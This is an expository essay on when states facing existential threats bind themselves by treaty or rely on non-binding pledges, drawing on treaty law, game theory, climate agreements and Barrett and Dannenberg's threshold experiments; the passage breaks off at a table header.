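# When states accept binding international commitments under existential threat

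## Binding commitments, voluntary pledges and threats to survival

States whose survival is in danger sometimes bind themselves by treaty, sometimes make only political promises, and sometimes leave treaties they joined in calmer years. Ukraine was uneasy about Russia and still had Soviet nuclear warheads on its soil when it joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the NPT) in December 1994, which legally bound it to have no nuclear weapons of its own. Finland, also worried about Russia, left the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Its withdrawal took effect in January 2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026).

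Both governments feared Russia, so fear of an enemy cannot by itself explain whether a state accepts a binding commitment. Loose vocabulary makes such cases harder to compare. People call a treaty "toothless" when they mean that it is vague, or "binding" when they mean that somebody will punish a breach. They also use "existential" for the loss of an island to the sea, the fall of a government and the extinction of humanity.

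### Treaties and pledges

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". The agreement's title does not matter, so a "memorandum" can be a treaty. States can consent to be bound by signing, by exchanging documents, by ratifying after signature, or by acceding (joining a treaty that others have negotiated). Signature alone often does not bind a state. If a state has signed subject to ratification, its only duty in the meantime is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A state that never consents has no obligations under the treaty, even if that state is the source of the danger.

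Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. Fear alone therefore does not invalidate a state's consent. A small country can validly sign a defence pact because it fears invasion by a neighbour, but if the neighbour masses troops on the border and extracts a treaty of submission, that treaty has no legal force.

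Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 obliges the parties to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 stops them from using their own domestic law as an excuse not to. These obligations can make it harder to cooperate with allies. Sweden is still a party to the landmine ban, while Finland, a NATO ally, is bringing mines back. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the Swedish defence research agency FOI has warned that Sweden's strict reading of the ban bars Swedish troops from planning or operating alongside those mines.

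The Vienna Convention offers much less when a party cheats. Its default remedy for a serious breach is to let the other parties stop performing too, and it provides no fines or police force. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may suspend or end the agreement. In a larger one, the others can do so if they all agree, and any single party can suspend its own performance if one state's breach radically changes every party's position, as it might in a disarmament treaty.

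A voluntary pledge is not legally binding, but jurists are still working out exactly how to distinguish it from a binding commitment. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, took up the question in 2023. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the first results as chair of its drafting committee. The draft covers written agreements between states or international organisations which, as such, create no rights or obligations under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants intended. The Commission then provisionally adopted a text, which Santalova sets out clause by clause in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*. Under that text, an express statement that an agreement is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to settle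 the matter. The word "normally" allows for drafters who contradict themselves, for example by disclaiming any legal effect in one clause and providing for the settlement of disputes in another.

An agreement that does not say whether it is binding is harder to classify. According to *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), lawyers assume that an important agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Some members of the Commission reject that inference, and the list of indicators that would replace it is not due until 2027. Until then, a threatened state that accepts a vaguely worded assurance from a protector may find that they disagree about whether it was binding.

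According to Abbott and colleagues, a state can bring legal claims and use legal remedies under a treaty, whereas under a pledge it can complain and retaliate politically. They concede that nobody had yet shown that this difference changes behaviour much where no court is involved. Their evidence that it does is the care states take over wording, which is suggestive but rather weak, since diplomats are careful about wording in general.

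### Obligation, precision and delegation

Agreements differ in more than whether they are binding. Abbott and colleagues measure how law-like an arrangement is, or its "legalization", on three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The three can vary independently.

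| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPs, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | High | Fairly high | Almost none |
| 1975 Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe | None, explicitly | Moderate | Little |

(The top row has aged. The WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. The obligations of TRIPs outlived it, which illustrates the independence of the scales rather well.)

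The 1963 test ban is a typical security treaty. Abbott and colleagues put the US–Soviet arms control treaties in the same category because they are binding and precise but give no outside authority the power to rule on disputes. The obligation is also weaker than it looks, since most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the 1963 treaty that lets a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

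A binding treaty can also require almost nothing specific. Article VI of the NPT commits the parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, and it is hard to say what conduct short of open refusal would violate it. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was equally binding but consisted mostly of exhortation. The Montreal Protocol added precise duties two years later.

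In climate policy, the binding agreement is less specific than the non-binding one. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026), in *Climate Change*, point out that the Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty but, unlike the earlier Kyoto Protocol, sets no binding emission targets. The parties must submit national plans every five years and report on progress every two, but each state writes its own plan. The Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021 is not a treaty, but it includes a specific figure, a 45 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 relative to 2010. Criddle and Fox-Decent add that the parties regard the Pact as binding and authoritative. This seems too strong, since Criddle and Fox-Decent themselves class the Pact as "soft law", but they are right that a decision adopted by all the parties can help to settle the meaning of open-ended articles in the treaty.

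Precision also differs from strictness. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign that tells them to go slowly than for one that sets the limit at 55.

The definition excludes enforcement for two reasons. Few international institutions could meet a definition that required a sovereign with the power to coerce. And if "law-like" already meant "obeyed", nobody could ask whether making an agreement more law-like causes states to obey it. Under international law, a state that breaches an obligation owes reparation, and injured states may take proportionate countermeasures, but the injured states have to do most of the enforcing themselves.

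The International Court of Justice's unanimous advisory opinion on climate change, issued in July 2025, does not close this gap. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the opinion requires parties to the Paris Agreement to act with due diligence in the measures they take. This is a legal duty, but it leaves them considerable discretion. The opinion itself is persuasive but not binding, according to Just Security's *Climate-Vulnerable States Vindicated in the Hague* (2025).

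### Whose survival, and what threatens it

A threat to survival can come from an enemy, from a danger that everybody shares, or from inside the state, and each gives governments different incentives.

*Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) connects Finland's plan to resume making mines at home with Russia's military build-up along NATO's northern flank. When a state fears that another government may attack, giving up a weapon helps that government, unless it gives up something too and its compliance can be checked. Promises from third parties, however, become more valuable. A state can therefore, without inconsistency, respond to the same fear by moving towards a defence treaty and away from a weapons ban.

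Climate change is the standard case of a shared danger. UNRIC's *Climate* reports that a judge in the 2025 proceedings called it an "urgent and existential threat". For some states, the threat is close to literally existential. Criddle and Fox-Decent describe Kiribati, a Pacific country of about 119,000 people with most of its land less than two metres above the sea. Estimates put sea-level rise there by 2100 at 520 to 910 millimetres, possibly much more, and storms and high water will probably make the islands uninhabitable long before they disappear.

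No government is trying to cause global warming, so there is nobody to deter. The difficulty is that each large emitter wants warming to stop but wants the others to bear the cost. At the Glasgow climate summit, China and India accepted a "phasedown" of coal power only after resisting a phase-out. The danger is also shared very unequally. Kiribati may become uninhabitable, while the states whose emissions determine how much the planet warms expect to survive the damage. Kiribati emits almost nothing, so it cannot offer emissions cuts of its own in exchange for theirs.

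An internal threat endangers the survival of a regime or faction, and may not endanger the country. A ruler who fears a coup may refuse an agreement that would make the population safer, because inspectors or promised elections would loosen the regime's hold. In a civil war, the weaker side faces a commitment problem. The government may sincerely offer an amnesty, but it has less reason to keep its word once the rebels disarm, and the rebels can foresee this. Only an outsider's protection is likely to reassure them. The law of treaties is also of limited help. The Vienna Convention applies to agreements between states, so it doesn't cover a peace accord between a government and rebels, though the accord may have legal force on other grounds.

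Real cases mix these kinds of threat. During the Cold War the superpowers were enemies, and nuclear war between them endangered both.

### Three strategic situations

Game theory can model the incentives with two states, A and B, that can each restrain themselves or arm. The table ranks the outcomes for A in two games, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). B's rankings are symmetrical.

| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoners' dilemma | Coordination game |
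|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Arm | Restrain | 4 | 3 |
| Arm | Arm | 2 | 2 |
| Restrain | Arm | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoners' dilemma, state A gets a higher payoff by arming, whatever state B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B arms. The same is true for B, so both arm and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Signing an agreement doesn't change these payoffs unless a state loses something by breaking it.

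Repetition can deter cheating. Suppose the numbers measure amounts as well as ranks, the states meet repeatedly, and each values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one. If each will arm forever once the other has cheated, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and cheating is worth 4 now plus 2*d*/(1 − *d*) later. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when *d* is at least one half. The Vienna Convention's remedy, under which the injured party stops performing too, works in roughly this way. It fails badly if the cheated state may not survive the first betrayal, because the would-be cheat knows that a conquered country will not retaliate in the next round.

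The coordination game swaps only the top two ranks, so A now prefers mutual restraint to arming alone. A therefore wants to restrain if B restrains, but still wants to arm if B arms. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If the numbers are again treated as amounts, A should restrain if it thinks the chance that B will do so is at least one half. The obstacle is doubt about the other side rather than temptation to exploit it, and a clear public promise may be enough to remove that doubt. Abbott and colleagues observe that precise but non-binding standards are common in such settings. A shared catastrophe can turn the first game into the second if it is terrible enough, and certain enough to follow from one side's arming, that exploiting the other's restraint stops being attractive.

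The security dilemma concerns how states come to misjudge which game they are in. Suppose A wants only to be safe and buys long-range missiles to deter an attack. B cannot see A's motives, but it can see that the missiles reach its capital, so it buys some too. A takes this as proof that B was hostile all along. Both would have preferred mutual restraint and neither set out to exploit the other, but each is now less safe. How bad the problem gets depends a good deal on the weapon. Anti-personnel mines in Finnish soil are a mild case, because they cannot be used to attack Russia. Missiles that suit deterrence and a first strike equally well are about the worst, because B cannot infer A's intentions from them.

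## Why states choose a treaty or a pledge

Rivals that both want restraint can promise it in a treaty or in a less formal pledge, and the seriousness of the subject does not determine which they choose. The most dangerous crisis of the nuclear age, over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, ended without a treaty. President Kennedy and Premier Khrushchev exchanged letters in which the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles and the United States promised not to invade the island. Kennedy's brother Robert delivered further promises to the Soviet ambassador in person because Washington thought them too sensitive to write down. The same two governments later spent years negotiating formal texts to limit their nuclear forces.

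Informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation, according to Lipson (1991) in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, and states use them for important matters as well as minor ones. Guzman and Meyer (2010) point out in *International Soft Law* that this is odd. International promises are hard to enforce, so one would expect governments to make them more believable, most obviously by using treaties. Yet governments routinely leave important final agreements legally unenforceable, which large companies rarely do.

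### What a treaty adds

Lipson argues that a state visibly stakes its reputation on a promise when it signs a treaty. If it breaks the promise, other states will offer less in exchange for its next one. In the text reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), Lipson compares reputation to a bond that a state forfeits by cheating. How well the bond works depends on the immediate gain from cheating, the future benefits at risk, how heavily the state discounts them, and how much the particular breach would damage its reputation. A breach that nobody sees does no such damage, and some governments have no good reputation to lose. Hitler and Stalin still found their 1939 pact useful because each got his share of Eastern Europe at once.

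Andrew Guzman takes this reasoning further. According to *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (Raustiala 2008), Guzman thinks hard law is much like a promise written on special red paper that everyone takes to mean "really, really serious". A government could then raise or lower its commitment in other ways, such as by changing the treaty's design or staking its reputation outside the treaty, and legal form alone wouldn't matter very much. Raustiala agrees to some degree.

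The red-paper view leaves out what happens inside the state. Bodansky's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (Carnegie Council, 2015) draws on work by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal to explain it. Ratification usually needs the legislature's approval, so it shows that support extends beyond the leader who signed. Officials may feel obliged to obey the law even if nobody can make them. A treaty can also change bureaucratic routines and help domestic campaigners hold their government to its commitments, and courts can apply it if they have jurisdiction.

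How much ratification reveals depends on the country. Guzman and Meyer observe that authoritarian rulers seldom face a legislature that could refuse, and that in British-style parliamentary systems the government normally controls the vote. Even an American president can often avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by using an agreement that needs only simple majorities in both houses, or no vote at all. Ratification is therefore a much better signal from a government that might have lost the vote than from a dictator.

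States can get some of the same benefits without a treaty. Bodansky counts the non-binding Helsinki Final Act among the most successful human rights instruments, because regular review conferences drew attention to the Soviet bloc's record and gave dissidents something to organise around. Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) separates an agreement's legality from its substance (how much it demands) and its structure (how the parties monitor and respond to non-compliance). It calls binding agreements contracts and non-binding ones pledges, and allows no category in between.

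Scholars define "soft law" differently. Guzman and Meyer treat it as a spectrum between treaties and purely political positions. They say Abbott and Snidal also call a binding agreement soft if its terms are vague. Under that wider definition, a government can soften an agreement by making it less precise or delegating less authority, while keeping it legally binding. It can then reach an agreement sooner and give up less sovereignty.

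SALT II, the second US–Soviet treaty on strategic arms, shows that states can observe a treaty's limits without ratifying it. President Carter signed the treaty in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration also refused to ratify it, but undertook to observe its limits as long as Moscow did. The two governments broadly did so for several years, even past the date when the treaty would have expired, though Reagan accused the Soviets of violations. The arrangement relied mostly on reciprocity, and as Guzman and Meyer note, a threat to stop complying in response to the other side's violations works equally well with or without a treaty.

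### What a treaty costs

Treaties can take years to complete. Lipson cites a count of eight years for the 1963 test ban, more than three for the NPT, and seven for SALT II, which then failed in the Senate. Kennedy had only days to reach an agreement in the Cuban crisis. He also had reasons to keep it secret, since the bargain included removing outdated American missiles from Turkey and Italy, and admitting this would have hurt the United States' standing as a great power and its position in NATO. But secrecy also has a drawback. The secret commitments Britain and France made to each other before the First World War could not deter Germany, because Germany did not know about them.

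A treaty is also hard to adjust. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, set production quotas informally so that they can change them with the market, even though their economies depend on these quotas. Lipson thinks treaties suit nuclear arms control better, because major weapons take years to build and the other side can watch the work. Negotiators can then estimate what each side will give up under the limits for as long as the treaty lasts. They usually restrict the treaty to known weapons and give it an expiry date, since an unforeseen technology might make the bargain much worse for one side.

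A pledge makes it easier for a state to abandon a commitment that has become dangerous, but, as Guzman and Meyer point out, it also makes it easier for the state's enemy to do the same. Which effect matters more depends on the case, so a cautious state should not necessarily prefer a pledge.

Guzman and Meyer also argue that flexibility can let a leading state change the rules without everybody's consent. Their example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow non-binding guidelines on nuclear exports. Governments set up the group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and its guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States negotiated a deal for such trade anyway in 2005–2006, and the group allowed it in September 2008. Guzman and Meyer see this as a way round the veto that every state holds over treaty amendments. They concede that such changes can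 leave other states worse off, and a government that relied on the old guidelines for its safety might well object to calling the new ones more efficient.

Bargaining over a treaty can delay disarmament, because each side has a reason to keep weapons it no longer needs so it can trade them. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reports this among the arguments for informal arms control. It cites the 1991 US and Russian Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, parallel unilateral pledges to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons from Europe, as a qualified success for the informal approach.

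### Weighing deterrence against the cost of sanctions

Guzman and Meyer also explain the choice more exactly, with a theory they call loss avoidance. When a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay damages, so the other side gains what the company loses. Punishment between states mostly destroys value. If Russia violated an arms control agreement with the United States, other governments would trust Russia less, but the United States would not gain what Russia lost. Retaliation usually hurts both sides. A treaty therefore prevents some violations that a pledge would not, but it increases the parties' combined losses from the violations that still occur.

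Guzman and Meyer argue this in words, but an inequality makes the trade-off easier to see. Let *p* be the chance of a violation under a pledge and *t* the chance under a treaty. Let *H* be the net harm that a violation does to the parties jointly, *s* the joint cost of the sanctions that follow when a state breaks a pledge, and *S* the joint cost when it breaks a treaty. The treaty is the better choice if

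(*p* − *t*) × *H* > *t* × *S* − *p* × *s*

The left side is the harm from violations that the treaty deters, and the right side is the extra expected cost of sanctions. (Few treaties list penalties, so most of that cost comes from lost reputation and retaliation.)

Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty reduces violations from 30 per cent to 20 per cent, that each violation does harm of 100, and that sanctions for each violation cause further losses of 60 under a treaty and 5 under a pledge. The treaty then prevents 0.10 × 100 = 10 in harm but adds 0.20 × 60 − 0.30 × 5 = 10.5 in losses from sanctions, so the pledge is slightly better. In 70 cases out of 100, the parties would comply under either form. The treaty prevents a violation in 10 cases. In the other 20, a violation occurs under either form, and the treaty only increases the losses from sanctions.

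If each violation instead does harm of 1,000, the treaty saves 100 for the same 10.5 and is clearly the better choice. It would be worthwhile even if it reduced violations only from 30 per cent to about 28.4 per cent. Very high stakes might therefore seem enough reason to choose a treaty.

A larger *H* does not always favour a treaty, because the threat may also change how much the treaty deters. If violations stay at 30 per cent under either form, the left side is zero, while the right side is 0.30 × (60 − 5) = 16.5. The pledge is then the better choice however large *H* is. Lipson gives a reason to expect something like this when war looms. A good reputation brings benefits over years, and a government that may not survive the year will give later benefits much less weight. He calls it a paradox that states use treaties to seal alliances for war, the situation in which treaties are weakest.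 He adds that allies often do fight beside each other, but thinks that if the losses would be heavy, they decide mainly on the immediate gains and losses.

So it matters whose survival is in danger. If a violation would destroy the victim, *H* is enormous and even a little deterrence is valuable, but if the state tempted to cheat believes that compliance would destroy it, the deterrence may disappear. Both can be true between two nuclear rivals, and applying the inequality then requires an estimate of how much the treaty would still deter.

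Loss avoidance is also hard to apply to existential threats because Guzman and Meyer assume that states choose the form of agreement that maximises their joint gains. A country facing conquest does not care about the sum of its own losses and its neighbour's gains. It may want a treaty even when a pledge would maximise joint gains, and its neighbour may refuse a treaty even when a treaty would maximise them.

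### How pledges survive cheating

Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, finds the usual explanation for why states rely on easily broken pledges, that the partners are like-minded, unsatisfactory. There is nothing to enforce among states that agree completely, and a state that agrees only partly has reason to hide its disagreement. Ratifying a treaty would help to reveal which partners are serious because it is burdensome, but states are drawn to pledges partly because they avoid that burden.

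Verdier's own answer is the ability to change partners. In his model, a state known to cooperate willingly deals with another whose motives are hidden. If the first state has no other possible partner, the second can exploit it indefinitely. If the first state can leave, a partner that is only mildly tempted to cheat will cooperate, because cheating would mean replacing a reliable partner with an unknown one. A strongly tempted partner still cheats and moves on, but the damage is limited.

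This implies that informal cooperation should be common when great powers can realign freely, and that treaties should dominate when the world has divided into hostile camps. Verdier finds roughly this pattern over two centuries. After 1815 the five great powers of Europe managed crises through ad hoc conferences, and any two that were negotiating had three other possible partners. By 1907 they had formed two rigid blocs with detailed alliance treaties. By the mid-1950s, during the Cold War, about 50 countries had formal mutual-assistance agreements with one superpower or the other. After the Cold War, governments made more use of informal arrangements such as the Proliferation Security Initiative, which aims to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction.

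Verdier picked the historical cases to illustrate the model, so they are suggestive but do not test it. Some other cases fit less well. The Cuban settlement and the observance of SALT II were informal deals made at the height of bipolar rivalry, and NATO went on admitting members by treaty long after the Soviet bloc had gone. The mechanism is still plausible, and it implies that pledges are less likely to work between enemies, because a state can look for another ally but cannot replace a neighbour that threatens it.

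### Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris

Climate negotiators have tried three combinations of legal force and participation in under twenty years. Bodansky says an agreement's effectiveness depends on its ambition, how many states take part and how far they comply, so legal force can improve compliance but still make the agreement less effective if it reduces ambition or participation.

| | Legal form | National targets | Participation |
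|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Treaty | Binding | 37 states with targets |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Political agreement | Not binding | Many states with pledges, but no formal adoption |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Treaty | Not binding | Nearly every state |

The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol partly because the targets were binding and the Senate would not have consented. Bodansky thinks far fewer countries would have made pledges at Copenhagen if the pledges had been legally binding. But states can still block a non-binding text. The Copenhagen conference worked by consensus, so objections from a small group led by Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela stopped it from adopting the Accord. The Paris Agreement is a treaty with non-binding targets, and nearly every state signed it.

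This change may not explain the whole rise in participation. Few countries had targets under Kyoto, partly because its negotiators did not expect developing countries to accept any. A clean test would vary only the legal form, and Bodansky reports that two decades of research had produced no definitive answer.

Harstad (2018) models Paris-style negotiations in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*. Each country proposes only its own contribution, and then all of them must accept the whole set or wait and start again. If every country knew exactly how impatient the others were, each could trim its pledge slightly without provoking a rejection, and they would keep trimming until each pledged only what it would have done anyway. Uncertainty about the others' patience prevents this, because a low pledge might cause a harmful delay. Countries therefore give some weight to each other's gains, but under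 a standard assumption about the uncertainty (a symmetric distribution with a single peak), it is less than half the weight they give their own.

Pledges are therefore shallower than the targets in a fully negotiated bargain if membership is fixed, but membership can change, and shallow commitments attract more members. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that each unit of emissions a country cuts is worth 1 to every other country, and that cutting *x* units costs the country *x*²/2. If *k* countries take part and each gives weight *w* to the others' gains, each will cut *w*(*k* − 1) units. A country that quits saves its own cost, but each remaining member cuts *w* units less. Staying is worthwhile only if *k* is at most 1 + 2/*w*, which allows 3 members in a full bargain (*w* = 1) and 9 under pledges with *w* = ¼.

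| Situation | Full bargain | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 9 countries, none certain to join | 3 join, total cut 6 | 9 join, total cut 18 |
| 4 countries, none certain to join | 3 join, total cut 6 | 4 join, total cut 3 |
| 9 countries, 7 certain to join | 7 join, total cut 42 | 9 join, total cut 18 |

Harstad similarly finds that pledge-and-review is preferable when many countries could contribute but few will take part whatever the rules. He argues that the world moved closer to these conditions between Kyoto and Paris, as emerging economies became important to climate policy and seven countries that had signed Kyoto declined to contribute to its second round of commitments. The model may also explain why Kyoto's targets were legally binding and those under Paris are not. Deeper cuts tempt countries more to cheat, so they require a stronger commitment.

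The economists Christian Gollier and Jean Tirole, whom Harstad quotes, are much more critical of the Paris procedure, calling it "completely inadequate". Harstad built his model with the two agreements in view, so its ability to reproduce their differences shows that the switch could have been sensible, not that it reduced emissions. The conclusion also depends on contributions adding up. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so wide participation can make up for modest cuts. This no longer holds if a single defector can cause the catastrophe. The calculation changes again if the danger has a threshold, a case researchers have studied in laboratory experiments.

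Scholars still dispute whether legal force makes states promise more or less. Guzman and Meyer share Raustiala's view that a state which gets its way on a non-binding form can be made to accept more demanding content in return. On this view, a pledge may change behaviour more than a treaty would. Binding targets can be undemanding. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* recounts that Kyoto measured cuts against emissions in 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge reductions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally in a 1996 article that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway.

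The opposing argument is that a treaty can lead a state to promise more by giving it some confidence that others will keep their word. Bodansky accepts both effects and suggests that the balance depends on whether a government is more afraid of being bound to a burdensome commitment or of being let down by the other parties. Kiribati would give up little by binding itself to emissions cuts but could suffer greatly if large emitters broke their promises, so it has good reason to want those promises to be binding. A state that thinks it may need a weapon to survive an invasion has more reason to fear being bound. If it agrees to restraint at all, it will probably want to be able to withdraw easily.

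## When fear of a shared catastrophe is enough to make states cooperate

A state has little reason to break an agreement if the breach would bring disaster on itself. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), the economist Scott Barrett works out when a shared danger has this effect. He assumes that something abrupt and very damaging, such as the loss of the polar ice sheets, will happen unless total emissions cuts reach a certain threshold. If every country knows where the threshold is and has enough to lose from falling short of it, each will prefer to do its share as long as the others do theirs, even without outside punishment. If nobody knows where the threshold is, fear of the catastrophe is usually not enough to make countries cooperate.

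### Barrett's threshold model

Suppose that *N* identical countries each decide how much to cut their emissions. One country's cut is *q* and the total is *Q*. Every unit that anybody cuts is worth *b* to each country, because it slows gradual warming. A country pays *C*(*q*) for its own cut. *T* is the threshold, the total cut needed to avoid catastrophe, and *X* is what each country loses if the total falls short. A country's payoff is

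*bQ* − *C*(*q*) if *Q* is at least *T*

*bQ* − *C*(*q*) − *X* if *Q* is less than *T*

No country can reach *T* alone. In Barrett's version, each further unit costs more than the last. The arithmetic is easier with the costs used in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2012), which tested the theory on paid volunteers. Players in groups of ten (*N* = 10) bought poker chips instead of cutting emissions, and the threshold was 150 chips. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each, representing ordinary emissions cuts, and up to ten more at €1.00 each, representing the more expensive removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group (*b* = 0.05).

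If everyone buys 15 chips, each player spends 10 × €0.10 + 5 × €1.00 = €6.00 and receives 150 × €0.05 = €7.50, a gain of €1.50. If the group lets the catastrophe happen, its best option is to buy only the cheap chips. Each player then spends €1.00 and receives €5.00, a gain of €4.00, but loses *X*. Avoiding the catastrophe is therefore worthwhile for the group if *X* is at least 4.00 − 1.50 = €2.50.

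A single player instead compares buying 15 chips with buying none when the other nine buy 15 each. A player who buys none still receives 135 × €0.05 = €6.75, but the group misses the threshold and the player loses *X*. (Buying a few chips is worse than buying none, because even a cheap one costs twice what it returns to the buyer.) Buying 15 is better only if *X* is at least 6.75 − 1.50 = €5.25.

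Between €2.50 and €5.25, the players are in a prisoners' dilemma. All would gain from avoiding the catastrophe, but each would rather keep the money. Above €5.25, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to contribute if the others will. Contributing nothing is also stable, because nobody can buy 150 chips alone.

Barrett and Dannenberg set *X* at €15, well inside the coordination range, but a player still needs some trust in the others. If the others do their share, a player gains 15.00 − 5.25 = €9.75 more by contributing than by holding back. If they contribute nothing, a player who contributes loses €5.25. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the others will do their share is at least 5.25/15, or 35 per cent.

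The two limits differ because the group counts what each chip pays to all ten players, while the buyer counts only their own share. The gap can be much wider than in the experiment. In one of Barrett's examples, with 20 countries and rising costs, a catastrophe is worth avoiding if it would cost each country at least 50, but the countries can coordinate to avoid it only if it would cost each at least 420.5. Between those values, a treaty in this example fails completely. A loss can therefore be disastrous and still be too small to hold countries to an agreement, if each would save a great deal by shirking.

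Barrett uses a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008 to show what a treaty could add. Six players received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it did not, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Paying €20 each would leave everyone with €20, while paying nothing would leave an expected €4. Only five of the ten groups reached the target, and Barrett thinks the others failed mainly because the players could not communicate.

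A treaty could also specify in advance what happens if a country leaves. The five remaining members would pay in €84, or €16.80 each. The sixth could then pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and expect to keep €4. Either way, it would do worse than if it had stayed and kept €20. Barrett's argument works only if the five can commit to their €84 before the sixth decides, and he justifies this mainly by the rule of international law that treaties bind their parties. Legal obligation therefore matters in the model even though nobody enforces it within the game. The plan is still risky. At exactly €84, the sixth country expects to keep the same amount whether or not it saves the group, so the others would want to pay a little more. Even then, they would be relying on a country that had just left the treaty to act sensibly.

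### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and ran four versions of the chip game, each with ten groups of ten. The instructions did not mention climate change. After five practice rounds in changing groups, each group played once for money. Every player first proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual contribution, knowing that neither was binding. After seeing everyone's proposals and pledges, all ten players made their actual contributions at the same time.

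In the first version, the players knew the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the second, they knew the threshold, but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was €15, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel chose the uncertain values after everyone had contributed.

When the threshold is uncertain, the theory predicts that contributions should instead fall to zero. Each chip between the 100th and the 200th lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer (1 per cent of €15), and also pays back €0.05. The group as a whole gains ten times that total, or €2.00. An expensive chip costs €1.00, so the group would do best to buy all 200, but no player has a selfish reason to buy an expensive one. If everybody stops at ten cheap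 chips, the total is only 100 and the catastrophe happens anyway, so the cheap chips are not worth buying either.

| Version | Average proposal for the group | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Outcome in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 152 | 147 | 151 | Catastrophe avoided in 8 |
| Loss uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | Catastrophe avoided in 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 | Catastrophe certain in 9, 93% likely in 1 |
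| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | Catastrophe certain in 7, 80–91% likely in 3 |

When the players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. When they did not, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four, and a spin of the wheel then resulted in catastrophe for all four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. Countries may therefore not need to know how bad a catastrophe would be to cooperate, provided they expect it to be bad enough.

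Contributions did not fall to zero, although the theory predicted they would. When the threshold was uncertain, about three players in ten gave nothing, and slightly more gave exactly the ten cheap chips. The contributions did not help avoid the catastrophe, since most groups did not reach even the lowest possible threshold.

Uncertainty about the threshold also changed how players used pledges. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged, although nothing obliged them to. When it was uncertain, 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged if the loss was known, and 75 per cent did if the loss was unknown. Only about a third of these players proposed 200, the best total for the group. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they used proposals to get others to contribute and thought a lower total more believable.

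The sample was small, but the difference is too large to put down to luck. Both failures with a known threshold happened because one player gave far less than promised, while the rest of the group behaved as expected. Groups that faced an uncertain loss all gave slightly more than 150, enough to cover a small shortfall.

### How much uncertainty is too much

Scientists may be able to narrow down a threshold without finding it exactly. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated how narrow the range would have to be. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width *W*. One more chip within the range then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/*W*, so it is worth *X*/*W* + *b* to the player who buys it. An expensive chip costs €1.00. With *X* = 15 and *b* = 0.05, a player has reason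 to buy it if 15/*W* + 0.05 is at least 1, which requires *W* to be no more than 15.8.

They tested the prediction with 500 students, again in groups of ten, and centred every range on 150.

| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
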